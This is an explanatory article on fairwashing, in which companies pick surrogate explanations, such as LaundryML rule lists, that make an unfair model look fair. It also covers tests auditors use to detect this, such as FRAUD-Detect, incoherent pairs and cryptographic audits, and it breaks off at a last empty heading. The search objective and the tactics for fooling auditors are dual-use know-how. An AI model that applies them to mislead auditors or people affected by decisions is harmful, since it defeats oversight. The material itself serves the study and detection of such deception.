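# Fairwashing: after-the-fact explanations that make an unfair model look fair

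## What fairwashing is

Fairwashing is the practice of explaining an unfair machine-learning model with a simpler model that agrees with most of its decisions but looks fairer. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues introduced the idea in *Fairwashing* (2019). They had in mind companies that use such models for decisions with serious consequences, such as credit scoring, and then have to explain those decisions to customers or an auditor.

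Suppose a lender uses a trained model to decide on loans. A hundred men and a hundred women apply, and the model approves 50 of the men and 30 of the women. When some applicants complain, the lender gives them a short list of rules and says this is roughly how its model decides. Applied to the same 200 people, the rules approve 42 men and 38 women. They reject 8 men the model approved, approve 8 women the model rejected, and match the model's decision in the other 184 cases.

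The lender's model is a *black box*, which means outsiders can see its decisions but not its inner workings. The list of rules is a *post-hoc explanation*, an account of the model's decisions that is produced after the model is built rather than taken directly from the model itself. More exactly, it is a *surrogate*, a simple, readable model trained to imitate the black box. Small decision trees and linear formulas can also serve as surrogates. The explanation has to account for the model's decisions about a particular set of people, here the 200 applicants. They are called the *suing group*, whether or not anybody goes to court.

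Two numbers describe the surrogate. *Fidelity* is the share of cases on which it gives the same decision as the black box. For a surrogate $c$, a black box $b$ and a suing group $X$,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{I}\big(c(x) = b(x)\big),$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they differ. The lender's rules score 184/200, or 92%. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions,

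$$\big|P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=1) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=0)\big|,$$

where $\hat{y}=1$ is an approval and $s$ marks the group. The black box has a gap of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20. The rules have a gap of 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04.

A gap of 0.20 doesn't by itself prove that the lender did anything wrong, since the men and women who applied may differ in income or debts. There are many other measures of unfairness, but this one is appealing because it needs little information. Other common measures compare decisions with what later turned out to be true. Nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, and Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) point out in *Washing The Unwashable* that people who ask for an explanation don't normally have information about outcomes.

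A fidelity of 92% sounds reassuring. It says very little about the gap, because fidelity counts disagreements without regard to whom they favour. Here are three surrogates that all disagree with the lender's model on exactly 16 people:

| | Men approved | Women approved | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's model | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | – |
| Surrogate that errs against men and for women | 42 | 38 | 0.04 | 92% |
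| Surrogate whose errors cancel within each group | 50 | 30 | 0.20 | 92% |
| Surrogate that errs for men and against women | 58 | 22 | 0.36 | 92% |

With a hundred people in each group, each reversed decision widens or narrows the gap by 0.01, so a surrogate could remove the gap with 20 well-chosen reversals and still have a fidelity of 90%. Fewer reversals are needed when one group is a small minority. If the 200 applicants were 180 men and 20 women, with the same approval rates of 50% and 30%, a surrogate could remove the gap by approving four more women, and its fidelity would be 98%.

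### The 2019 definitions

Aïvodji and colleagues define fairwashing as "promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values", which is broad enough to include misleading advertising. Their more technical term, *rationalization*, means finding a readable surrogate model that approximates the black box but is fairer than it. They define rationalization separately for each of the two usual kinds of explanation.

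A *global explanation* describes the whole model, as the lender's rules do. (The 2019 paper's term is "model explanation".) Rationalizing it means finding a global surrogate $c_g$ such that

$$\epsilon(c_g, X, s) > \epsilon(b, X, s),$$

where $\epsilon$ is whatever fairness score one has chosen. A *local explanation*, or "outcome explanation", covers a single decision: why did the lender refuse this woman? The surrogate $c_l$ then only has to describe the black box in the neighbourhood of her case, $\mathcal{V}(x)$, a set of applicants similar to her, and the condition becomes $\epsilon(c_l, \mathcal{V}(x), s) > \epsilon(b, \mathcal{V}(x), s)$.

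The direction of the inequality is easy to misread because a higher score means fairer in these definitions. In their experiments, the authors instead report *unfairness*, which is the gap itself, so a lower value is fairer.

Neither inequality includes fidelity, so the definitions alone would cover absurd cases, such as a rule that refuses everybody. That rule has no gap, but it agrees with the lender's model on only 120 of 200 people. The paper therefore adds that rationalization leads to fairwashing when fidelity is high and unfairness is significantly lower than the black box's. It sets no general threshold for "high" or "significantly". Shamsabadi and colleagues later measured the reduction in unfairness by subtracting the surrogate's gap from the black box's, which gives 0.16 for the lender.

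The 2019 fidelity measure is much weaker for local explanations. It is 1 if the surrogate gives the same decision as the black box for the person whose decision is being explained, and 0 otherwise. The rule that refuses everybody therefore scores 1 for any refused applicant, and it also shows no gap among her neighbours. A local surrogate's fidelity of 1 is not comparable to a global surrogate's fidelity of 92%.

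The term now also covers a related deception. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) use it for a platform that connects auditors to a compliant model while serving the public a discriminatory one. This differs from the 2019 sense, in which the auditor gets a flattering description of the model the public uses.

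### Why a company would do it

Aïvodji and colleagues consider a company that fears an audit of its model's fairness. The law gives people some claim to an explanation; they cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, though lawyers dispute how far that right extends. But the rules they cite don't specify what makes an explanation valid, so the company can choose among many surrogates. It can generate a batch that all imitate the black box well, check the gap each one shows, and hand over the one that suits it.

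Shamsabadi and colleagues describe an example involving a bank. Customers who suspect bias send their data and the decisions they received to an auditor, who demands a readable model that explains those decisions. A dishonest bank supplies one that makes the decisions look fair and based only on innocuous features. The customers then lose their chance to contest the refusals.

The argument's step about choice looks solid as far as counting goes. There are about five billion billion ways to choose 8 of the 50 approved men and 8 of the 70 refused women, and each gives a fidelity of 92% and a gap of 0.04. However, a surrogate has to be readable, and most of these choices don't correspond to any rule a person could read. Only experiments can settle whether short rule lists can hit the target on real data, and the algorithm LaundryML was written to find out. More generally, Hinns, Goethals and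 colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, note that there are often many surrogates with comparable fidelity and different levels of fairness.

The weaker step is the assumption that people will judge the model by its surrogate. Anyone who has the lender's 200 decisions and knows each applicant's sex can count the approvals and get 50 and 30 without an explanation. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2021), in *What will it take to generate fairness-preserving explanations?*, grant that a direct calculation might expose the unfairness, but reply that people who rely on explanations may not have the information to do it. That seems right for a single applicant, who knows only the decision on her own application. It is less obviously right for an auditor who has the records of a whole group of applicants suing the lender, unless the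 group is unrepresentative. If only refused applicants sue, for example, their records show no difference in approval rates between men and women.

### Understating a gap and hiding a feature

The lender's rules make the difference between men and women look smaller than it is. This is an *understated gap*. An explanation can also leave out a feature that the black box uses, such as race. This *hidden feature* is a separate problem, although people often discuss the two together.

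Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, built an example from American bail records. Their model uses race and gender to predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime if released. They then produced an explanation that leaves out both and uses factors that law students had told them a bail model should consider, such as earlier time in jail and missed court dates. Its predictions match the model's on about 98% of test cases.

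This is possible because features can carry overlapping information. If a person's postcode largely reveals their race, rules about postcodes can reproduce decisions that the model based on race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the extreme case, in which a permitted feature and a prohibited one always have the same value. The black box approves whenever the prohibited feature is zero or more, and the explanation applies the same rule to the permitted feature. The two agree on every case that can occur, so the explanation has 100% fidelity even though it uses the wrong feature.

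At 100% fidelity the surrogate approves exactly the same people as the black box, so it has the same gap in approvals, even though it doesn't show the feature. Conversely, suppose the lender's model never receives the applicant's sex and the difference in approvals comes entirely from income and job history. There is then no use of sex to hide, but a surrogate can still show a gap of 0.04 instead of the actual 0.20.

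Comparing the surrogate's approval rates with the black box's will catch an understated gap, but it will miss the most deceptive version of the bail explanation. Detecting a hidden feature requires varying that feature alone and checking whether the decision changes. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) illustrates this with a club bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives each of them some other plausible reason. A single rejected guest can't expose the discrimination from the reason they were given, but campaigners can expose it by sending several people to the door who differ only in skin colour.

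Hiding a feature doesn't require a false statement, either. Hinns and colleagues imagine a lender, Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. Bob truthfully tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with a somewhat higher income and two more years of work. He also knows that she would have got it if she were a man, but he doesn't tell her.

### Misleading without intent

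A surrogate can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Surrogates are usually trained to agree with the black box without regard to the gap, so whatever gap a surrogate has is a by-product of its errors. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a black box approves members of one group when their score is above 6 and members of the other when it is above 5. A surrogate trained honestly to use a single cut-off will place it at about 5.5 if the groups are equally large. This cut-off is wrong for both groups and hides the double standard.

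Honest errors can also make a model look worse than it is. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, construct an example in which a linear surrogate fits one group well and the other badly, and looks less fair than the black box. A surrogate can also wrongly suggest that a model uses a particular feature. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model to explain the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that the linear model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that this doesn't follow, since a surrogate may use quite different features from the model it imitates. If Rudin is right, ProPublica's surrogate may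 have used race when COMPAS did not, the reverse of the bail example.

Shamsabadi and colleagues express the difference between accident and intent as two optimization problems. The honest modeller maximizes fidelity. The fairwasher also maximizes fidelity, but keeps the surrogate's gap on the suing group below a limit set lower than the black box's own gap. The 2019 paper is about the second case, in which a company searches for a surrogate that makes its model look fair and chooses it for that reason. In their follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues accordingly call this an attack, in which an adversary manipulates explanations to under-report a model's unfairness. The intent lies in how the company searches, so an honest modeller could, with some bad luck, arrive at the same rules that approve 42 men and 38 women.

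## Computer experiments: LaundryML and its follow-up

Aïvodji and colleagues wrote LaundryML to show that a company could find flattering surrogates by a routine search. Its surrogates are *rule lists*, which are if-then rules in a fixed order with a default answer at the end. The first rule that applies decides the case. TISL Lab's *Fairwashing in machine learning* (2019), a summary from the lead author's research group, gives the example of a list that predicts whether somebody earns at least $50,000 a year. Its first rule predicts a high income for anyone with capital gains of at least $5,119, and its second predicts a low income for anyone single. The list therefore predicts a high income for a single person with capital gains that large.

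### How the algorithm works

The company first runs everyone in the suing group through the black box and records the decisions. It then treats those decisions as the right answers, regardless of whether an applicant would have repaid a loan. Because this step requires only the model's decisions, LaundryML works the same way for any kind of model.

The search adapts CORELS, an existing algorithm for learning rule lists from yes-or-no conditions such as "single" or "over 45". CORELS arranges the possible lists as a tree. The first level holds every condition that could come first, each of these branches into every condition that could come second, and so on. One of the 2019 experiments had 28 conditions, which gives 19,656 ways to choose and order three of them and about 11.8 million ways to choose and order five. To avoid checking every list, CORELS calculates the best score that any list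 starting with a given partial list could reach. If this is worse than the score of the best complete list found so far, it discards that branch. A search that runs to the end returns the best possible list. With many conditions, CORELS may have to stop early and return a good list that may not be the best.

In its original form, CORELS minimizes the share of wrong answers plus a small penalty for each rule. LaundryML adds the gap between groups:

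$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity, unfairness is the surrogate's own demographic parity gap, and $K$ is the number of rules. The weight $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much a small gap counts compared with fidelity. At $\beta = 0$ the gap doesn't count, and the search is honest. The length penalty $\lambda$ keeps the list readable. With $\lambda = 0.005$ and $\beta = 0$, an extra rule is worth adding to the lender's list only if it corrects more than one of the 200 decisions.

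Suppose the lender has two candidate surrogates with three rules each. One matches the model on 96% of applicants and shows the true gap of 0.20. The other is the flattering list with a fidelity of 92% and a gap of 0.04. Lower scores are better:

| | Fidelity | Gap | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate surrogate | 96% | 0.20 | 0.055 | 0.135 |
| Flattering surrogate | 92% | 0.04 | 0.095 | 0.075 |

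At $\beta = 0.5$, for instance, the flattering list scores 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.005 × 3 = 0.075. The honest search picks the accurate surrogate and the other search picks the flattering one, with the choice changing at $\beta = 0.2$.

The formula also makes fairwashing easier when the minority group is small. With a hundred men and a hundred women, reversing one decision to narrow the gap adds 0.005 to the disagreement and takes 0.01 off the gap, so it improves the score only when $\beta$ is above a third. With 180 men and 20 women, approving one more woman would add the same 0.005 to the disagreement but take 0.05 off the gap, so it would improve the score when $\beta$ is above about 0.09.

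One search yields one list, which is rarely the best on both fidelity and fairness, so LaundryML produces more. If the best list uses conditions on income, savings and job history, the algorithm repeats the search three times, banning one of these conditions each time. It puts the resulting lists in a queue ordered by score, takes the best one as its second list, and then bans that list's conditions one at a time in the same way. It also keeps track of the bans it has tried. In the 2019 experiments, it stopped after 50 lists.

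The paper leaves the final choice to "some other criteria" or to human inspection, so the company can apply preferences that aren't in the formula, such as whether the rules sound respectable.

The local version explains the decision about one person. It runs the same search on only the people in the suing group who most resemble her. In the experiments, these neighbours were the nearest 10% of the group. From the 50 lists, the authors selected the one that gave her the same decision as the black box and had the smallest gap among her neighbours.

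### The 2019 results

The experiments used two public datasets. Adult Income has 32,561 records from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism has 6,167 records of offenders in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Aïvodji and colleagues divided each dataset into three parts. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the first part, used the second as the suing group, and kept the third as a test set. The random forests were correct for about 84% of people in the income suing group and 66% in the recidivism suing group.

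Six values of $\beta$ and two of $\lambda$, with 50 lists for each combination, gave 600 lists per dataset. The authors kept those with no more than half the black box's gap and chose the most faithful of them:

| | Black box's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income (women and men) | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| ProPublica Recidivism (Black and white defendants) | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

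The income result demonstrates the idea reasonably well. The recidivism result is much less convincing, because a fidelity of 0.748 means that the explanation contradicts about a quarter of the decisions it is meant to explain. In any sizable suing group, many people would find that the rules predict the opposite of what the model predicted for them. The paper reports high fidelity only "in some cases".

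The winning recidivism list is also crude. As Aïvodji and colleagues print it, it amounts to this:

1. If the defendant has 16 to 27 prior offences, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if there are 9 to 14 prior offences, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant is over 45, predict no reoffending.
4. Otherwise, if there is an offence in the juvenile record's "other" category, predict reoffending.
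5. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Someone with exactly 15 prior offences slips past the first two rules. So does someone with 28.

This list doesn't mention race, and the winning income list doesn't mention gender, so both surrogates hide a feature as well as understate a gap. The paper checks this with FairML, a tool that estimates how much each feature matters to a model from the model's decisions alone. On Adult Income, being male was the second most important feature for the black box and the last for the surrogate. On ProPublica Recidivism, being white fell from 5th place to 13th. The objective doesn't penalize the use of race or gender, so the hiding seems to be a by-product. A list that sorts people by gender will usually show a large gap, and the search avoids large gaps.

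Further experiments on Adult Income replaced the random forest with three other kinds of model, including a neural network, and used three other measures of unfairness. LaundryML found usable surrogates every time. However, the 2019 results come from a single split of each dataset, and gaps of this size vary between samples. The income model's own gap was 0.13 in the suing group but 0.18 in the test set. This variation can't explain the reduction, because the black box and the surrogate were evaluated on the same people, but the exact figures may not be typical.

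The local results are probably less meaningful than the global ones, although they look stronger. The local experiments covered 2,634 women whom the income model had classified as low-income, which the paper treats as a rejection, and 285 Black defendants whom the other model predicted would reoffend. All of them had a gap above 0.05 among their neighbours. At $\beta = 0.9$, LaundryML found a list for every woman that matched the model's prediction for her and showed no gap. For every defendant, it found a list with at most half the black box's gap.

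A list with no rules and the default answer "low income" would match this result for all 2,634 women, just as a rule that refuses everybody gives the right answer for any refused applicant. An applicant might not be satisfied with such an explanation. The empty list also receives only a small penalty at $\beta = 0.9$, where disagreement has a weight of 0.1. If the model put a fifth of a woman's neighbours in the high-income class, the empty list would score 0.02, no more than the length penalty alone for a list of four rules.

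### The 2021 study

The follow-up by Aïvodji and colleagues is much broader. They trained two kinds of boosted model, a random forest and a deep neural network as black boxes on each of four datasets. They explained these with three types of surrogate: rule lists, decision trees and logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off. They measured unfairness by the demographic parity gap and by three measures that compare error rates between groups. All results are averages over ten random divisions of the data.

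LaundryML combined fidelity and unfairness into one score, whereas the follow-up set a ceiling on the surrogate's unfairness and searched for the most faithful surrogate below it. Repeating the search for 300 ceilings showed how much fidelity was lost with each reduction in unfairness. One run took about five minutes on an ordinary processor, so a company wouldn't need unusual resources.

The main results are for logistic regression. The last column below gives the fidelity that every surrogate exceeded when its unfairness was less than half the black box's, whichever measure of unfairness the authors used:

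| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Black boxes' demographic parity gap | Fidelity above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Income over $50,000 | Women and men | 0.16–0.17 | 92% |
| Bank Marketing | Who will open a term deposit | Ages 30–60 and others | 0.09–0.10 | 96% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Black and white defendants | 0.24–0.28 | 81% |
| Default Credit | Missed credit card payments | Women and men | 0.02–0.03 | 90% |

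The last row shows little because the Default Credit models had almost no gap to begin with. Halving it hides a difference of about a percentage point between women and men, which nobody is likely to need fairwashing for. The case for a general risk therefore depends on the other three datasets. Adult Income is the most persuasive of them because it has a sizeable gap and high fidelity.

COMPAS, which contains essentially the same Florida records as ProPublica Recidivism, is again the hardest dataset to fairwash. The authors conclude that fairwashed surrogates have only slightly lower fidelity than honest surrogates of the same type. Most of their results support this, but on COMPAS the logistic-regression surrogates lost between 11% and 13% of their fidelity on one of the four measures. On the other three, their fidelity stayed at around 93% or 94%.

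Rule lists, the kind of surrogate that LaundryML produces, did worse than logistic regression on Adult Income, with fidelities of about 86% to 88%. The limit on unfairness lowered their fidelity by less than 1% compared with rule lists built without it. Most of the disagreement between the rule lists and the original model came from reducing a complicated model to a short list. An auditor who saw a fidelity of 87% would have no reason to suspect manipulation, since an honest company would have reported roughly the same number.

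### New people and new models

A surrogate that the company has fitted to one suing group might fail on other people. If so, an auditor could test the explanation on a second group that the company has never seen. The 2019 paper offers some support for this approach. In its preliminary experiments, fidelity was slightly lower on the test set than on the suing group, and the authors warned that an explanation might not cover people who joined the suit later.

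The 2021 study tested this properly and found similar combinations of fidelity and unfairness on unseen people. Some surrogates lost a lot of fidelity, but most didn't, so checking for a drop in fidelity would miss most manipulated explanations. The two papers don't really contradict each other, since both found a small drop, and the larger study showed that it is usually too small to serve as evidence. Aïvodji and colleagues add that a company could shrink the drop further with existing methods for making fairness hold beyond the training data. But they suggest that a manipulated surrogate may have low fidelity for particular subgroups, which is close to the idea behind FRAUD-Detect, a later detection test.

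The "suing groups" in these experiments are random samples. Their members hadn't complained, and the unseen people came from the same random draw. Real complainants would mostly be people who had received unfavourable decisions, perhaps from one branch or one town. The experiments don't show whether a surrogate fitted to such a group would also work for the lender's other customers.

The follow-up paper also considers a company that updates its model after giving out an explanation. A surrogate was fitted to one of four black boxes and then compared with the other three. In an example from Adult Income, with the difference between women's and men's false positive rates capped at 0.05, the surrogate had a fidelity of 95% to the neural network it was built for, and 94%, 95% and 93% to the other models. This isn't very surprising, because the four black boxes agreed with one another on about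 95% or 96% of cases, so a surrogate that imitates one of them well will imitate the others nearly as well. In some combinations, though, the old surrogate no longer met the limit on unfairness. Still, a company that retrains the same sort of model on the same sort of data could probably keep using its old explanation.

### How much choice a company has

Fairwashing depends on there being many surrogates that are about equally faithful but show different gaps. Aïvodji and colleagues propose measuring this range directly by searching for the surrogates with the smallest and largest gaps at a given level of fidelity. If even the smallest gap is close to the black box's own, fairwashing will fail. With logistic regression and fidelities from 70% to 98%, the range was wider on Adult Income than on COMPAS, which fits the earlier results. The range shrinks toward zero as fidelity approaches 100%,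 because the surrogate then makes too few errors to change the gap much.

*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (Langlade, Ferry and colleagues, 2025) supports the general picture with exact calculations instead of approximations. The researchers computed the smallest and largest gaps that two kinds of readable model can have while remaining nearly as accurate as the best one. Among models within 1% of the best possible accuracy on the training data, they found some that strongly favoured a protected group and others that clearly disadvantaged it. Their models predict real outcomes, but the same calculation would apply to surrogates trained to predict the black box's decisions. The range of gaps might then be wider or narrower, since a model's decisions are often easier to predict than people's behaviour.

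Langlade and colleagues also found that tight limits on a model's size narrow the range considerably. This hinders fairwashing, because an explanation has to be short enough to read. A company that must explain its model in three rules has fewer flattering explanations to choose from than one that may use thirty, although the three rules will also describe the model less accurately.

### Other kinds of explanation

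Feature-attribution tools such as LIME and SHAP score how much each feature contributed to a decision. Researchers have also made these tools report innocuous reasons for discriminatory decisions. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more robust alternative that scores a feature by how well its value predicts the model's decisions on real cases. In each of ten experiments with credit and criminal-justice models that secretly relied on gender or race, this method ranked the secret feature first in more than 89% of explanations. LIME and SHAP did so in at most 5%, with one exception.

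The attacks in these experiments targeted LIME and SHAP, so the new method has not yet been tested against attacks designed to fool it. A feature can also predict a decision without causing it. Rawal and colleagues' method can score features that the model never receives, so a high score for race may mean only that race is correlated with something the model does use, such as a postcode.

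## Theorems and detection tests: what an auditor can establish

### What fidelity rules out

A surrogate with high fidelity can hide only so much of a gap. Reversing one decision changes that group's approval rate by 1 divided by the group's size, so it moves the gap furthest when the person belongs to the smaller group. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ of the $n$ people, narrowing the gap by $r$ takes at least $r \times n_{\min}$ reversals, and therefore

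$$1-\text{fidelity} \;\ge\; \frac{n_{\min}}{n}\times r.$$

For the lender, this gives 0.5 × 0.16 = 8%. The rules that approve 42 men and 38 women have a fidelity of exactly 92%, so no surrogate with a gap of 0.04 could be more faithful.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for a company that changes the answers it gives to an auditor. In one example, the audit covers 400 people, half from each group, and changing only two answers reduces the gap by 0.01.

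The 2019 paper by Aïvodji and colleagues doesn't calculate this limit on fidelity, but its results fall well below it. On Adult Income, LaundryML's surrogate reduced the gap from 0.13 to 0.058. If women made up about a third of the suing group, as they do in the dataset, this reduction required disagreement on only about 2.4% of cases, so the limit was near 97.6%. The surrogate's fidelity was 90.8%. On ProPublica Recidivism, the limit was at least 95.5%, whatever the sizes of the groups, and fidelity was 74.8%. Most of the disagreement therefore wasn't needed to narrow the gap.

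An auditor can also use the inequality to bound the real gap. If a company reports a fidelity of 92% and a surrogate gap of 0.04 for two groups of equal size, the real gap can't be more than 0.04 + 0.08/0.5 = 0.20. With 180 men and 20 women, the same figures would allow a gap as large as 0.84. Separate fidelity figures for each group would be much more useful, because a surrogate that disagrees with the model on 2% of the men and 2% of the women can't misstate the gap by more than 0.04, however few women there are.

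A surrogate with 100% fidelity can't understate the gap, but it can still hide the black box's use of a prohibited feature. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof, the permitted feature always equals the prohibited one. The black box and the surrogate would disagree about a person whose permitted feature was 1 and whose prohibited feature was −1, but no such person exists, so real records can't reveal the difference. An auditor has to make up such a profile and submit it to the black box.

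Their second theorem covers features that overlap imperfectly. Suppose that:

- an ordinary surrogate disagrees with the black box on 2% of cases;
- the best model that avoids the prohibited features disagrees with the black box on 3%;
- explaining that second model without the prohibited features costs another 1% in fidelity.

At worst, the errors along this chain add up, with the 3% counted twice, so some surrogate that avoids the prohibited features disagrees with the black box on at most 2 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 9% of cases. A company can therefore write a faithful explanation that leaves race out even if postcodes don't predict race perfectly.

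### The bouncer problem

A customer who receives one explanation of one decision can establish less than an auditor can. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that this customer can't tell whether a remote service discriminated, even if the explanation is logical and fits the facts of the case. A service that refuses somebody for a prohibited reason only has to find a second model that refuses the same person based on permitted features, and explain that model instead.

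Such a model always exists. For example, a rule could refuse anybody with exactly this person's permitted features and accept everybody else. Half of all possible models that use only permitted features would work. Reversing every decision of a model that gives the wrong answer for this person produces one that gives the right answer, so the two kinds are equally numerous.

If the real model is a decision tree, the service can produce a more convincing explanation by replacing each question about a prohibited feature with the branch that this person would have followed. In Le Merrer and Trédan's example, a club lets in visitors under 60 but turns away older ones who come in disguise. It tells a disguised 62-year-old that the disguise was the reason and doesn't mention age.

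The method needs a new substitute model for each person, which can produce contradictions. A 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, so the disguise can't have been the whole reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an *incoherent pair* if they have the same permitted features but receive different decisions. A model has at least one incoherent pair among its possible inputs if and only if it uses a prohibited feature. Finding one pair therefore proves that the model uses a prohibited feature, but an auditor who finds none can't rule this out without trying every possible input. The auditor also needs to know all the permitted features, because two people who seem to form a pair might differ in one the auditor doesn't know about, such as their savings.

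To estimate the odds of finding a pair, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 bank customers. They treated employment, sex and personal status, age, and being a foreigner as prohibited features. Giving one of these features a random value changed the decision in 8.09% of tests. Random values can produce implausible customers, so the researchers also copied the features from other real customers. Copying all four at once changed 4.25% of decisions, and copying only sex and personal status changed 0.27%.

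If each pair tested has an independent 4.25% chance of revealing a contradiction, testing 107 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one. The paper gives a figure of 160, which doesn't follow from this calculation. For sex and personal status alone, it would take about 1,700 pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan conclude that an isolated user has little hope of detecting the deception. That seems right, but an auditor with automated access could run 1,700 tests quickly unless the service limited queries.

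The odds also depend on how much the model discriminates. Suppose the lender's men and women are alike in every other respect, and the whole gap of 0.20 comes from the model favouring men. Changing an applicant's sex would then alter one decision in five, and 21 pairs would be enough for the same 99% chance. The rates on German Credit may be low largely because those networks made little use of the four features.

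### FRAUD-Detect

Shamsabadi and colleagues take up the case in which an auditor has a global surrogate and the real decisions about a suing group. Comparing the two gaps seems the obvious test, but they reject it because an honest surrogate can understate the gap too. Let $T$ be the share of people approved by the black box whom the surrogate also approves, and $F$ the share of people refused by the black box whom the surrogate approves. If both rates are the same for men and women, then

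$$\text{surrogate's gap} = (T-F)\times\text{black box's gap}.$$

Suppose an honest surrogate of the lender's model has $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$. It approves 45 of the 50 men the model approved and 5 of the 50 it refused, for a total of 50. It approves 27 of the 30 women the model approved and 7 of the 70 it refused, for a total of 34. The gap shrinks to 0.16, and the fidelity is 90%, lower than the dishonest surrogate's.

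| | T, men | T, women | F, men | F, women | Gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest surrogate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 90% |
| Flattering surrogate | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 92% |

Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude from this formula that nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing when the black box is unfair. That conclusion is too broad, because the formula covers only surrogates whose error rates are equal in both groups. A surrogate whose errors cancel out within each group still shows the full gap. The proof establishes that some understatement is normal, and that a large understatement normally requires the surrogate to treat the groups differently. For the flattering surrogate, at least four-fifths of the 0.16 reduction comes from differences between the error rates for men and women.

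Their test, FRAUD-Detect, looks for these differences. It calculates $T$, $F$ and the two complementary rates for each group, then compares the groups using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence is zero for the honest surrogate above. If it exceeds a threshold the auditor chooses, the test labels the surrogate as fairwashed.

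The divergence formula divides one group's rates by the other's, so a rate of zero can make it infinite. This happens with the flattering surrogate, which approves every woman the model approved and no man the model refused. With only 200 people, it makes more sense to compare the rates directly, which shows that every error about a man went against him and every error about a woman went in her favour.

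Shamsabadi and colleagues tried the test on COMPAS, Adult Income and Bank Marketing with four kinds of black box. In one COMPAS setting, where a decision tree explained a random forest, halving the tree's gap multiplied the divergence by four. The average increase over ten runs was smaller for the same two kinds of model, from 0.15 at what the paper calls 5% fairwashing to 0.23 at 50%. On Bank Marketing the figures were 0.048 and 0.054, so a threshold of 0.1 would not flag a typical surrogate at either level. An auditor would have to set the threshold separately for each dataset, perhaps by training a few honest surrogates on the same decisions.

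The choice of threshold matters even more when the company knows about the test. One COMPAS model had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, a company could find a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap and a divergence low enough to pass. With a threshold of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was 0.107. The paper describes the test as robust to an informed adversary, but a company could still hide half the gap under the stricter threshold. In the 2019 experiments, a reduction of that size was enough for a surrogate to count as successful.

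A positive result doesn't prove intent either. In the example from Dai and colleagues, the only errors of the honest surrogate with a single cut-off are wrongful approvals in one group and wrongful refusals in the other. The lender's flattering rules produce the same pattern, so FRAUD-Detect would flag the honest surrogate too.

### Measuring the gap directly

FRAUD-Detect needs the black box's real decisions and each person's group. An auditor who has these can ignore the surrogate and count each group's approvals. For finding out whether approval rates differ, this is simpler and more reliable than FRAUD-Detect. Shamsabadi and colleagues' reason for not comparing gaps concerns the company's conduct, and it doesn't make the approval counts less informative.

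The detection test is still useful to people who want to rely on the explanation. The lender's rules approve eight women whom the model refused, so women who use the rules to check whether they qualify may get a wrong answer. An auditor might also ask for an explanation to find out whether income accounts for the gap. A count of approvals can't show this, and an explanation that makes opposite errors about men and women is a poor guide to it.

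Direct measurement can also mislead, because the gap is estimated from a sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers selected samples that looked fair but stayed close to the biased data they came from. An auditor should therefore be wary of records the company has picked.

The company may also give the auditor different answers from those it gives customers. Godinot and colleagues propose a way to make this harder. The company first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of them using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up database entries without revealing which ones. Because the company doesn't know which cases the auditor will use, it would have to falsify answers throughout the larger set to deceive the auditor.

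The auditor can catch the company by including some cases whose real decisions are already known. Godinot and colleagues calculated the chance of detection when a company wants to hide half of a COMPAS model's racial gap of 0.164. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 cases, the company has to change 39 answers, and an auditor with 50 known cases has a 68% chance of noticing. If the auditor secretly draws those 1,389 cases from a set of 2,778, the company has to change 156 answers, and the chance rises to 90%. Secret sampling helps much less when the minority is small. For a hate-speech classifier with a minority group of 8% and a gap of only 0.008, it raised the chance of detection from 1.5% to 2.8%.

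A group suing the company gives the auditor many known cases, because the company can't change decisions that people have already received. However, the complainants may not be typical customers.

### Changing the model after the audit

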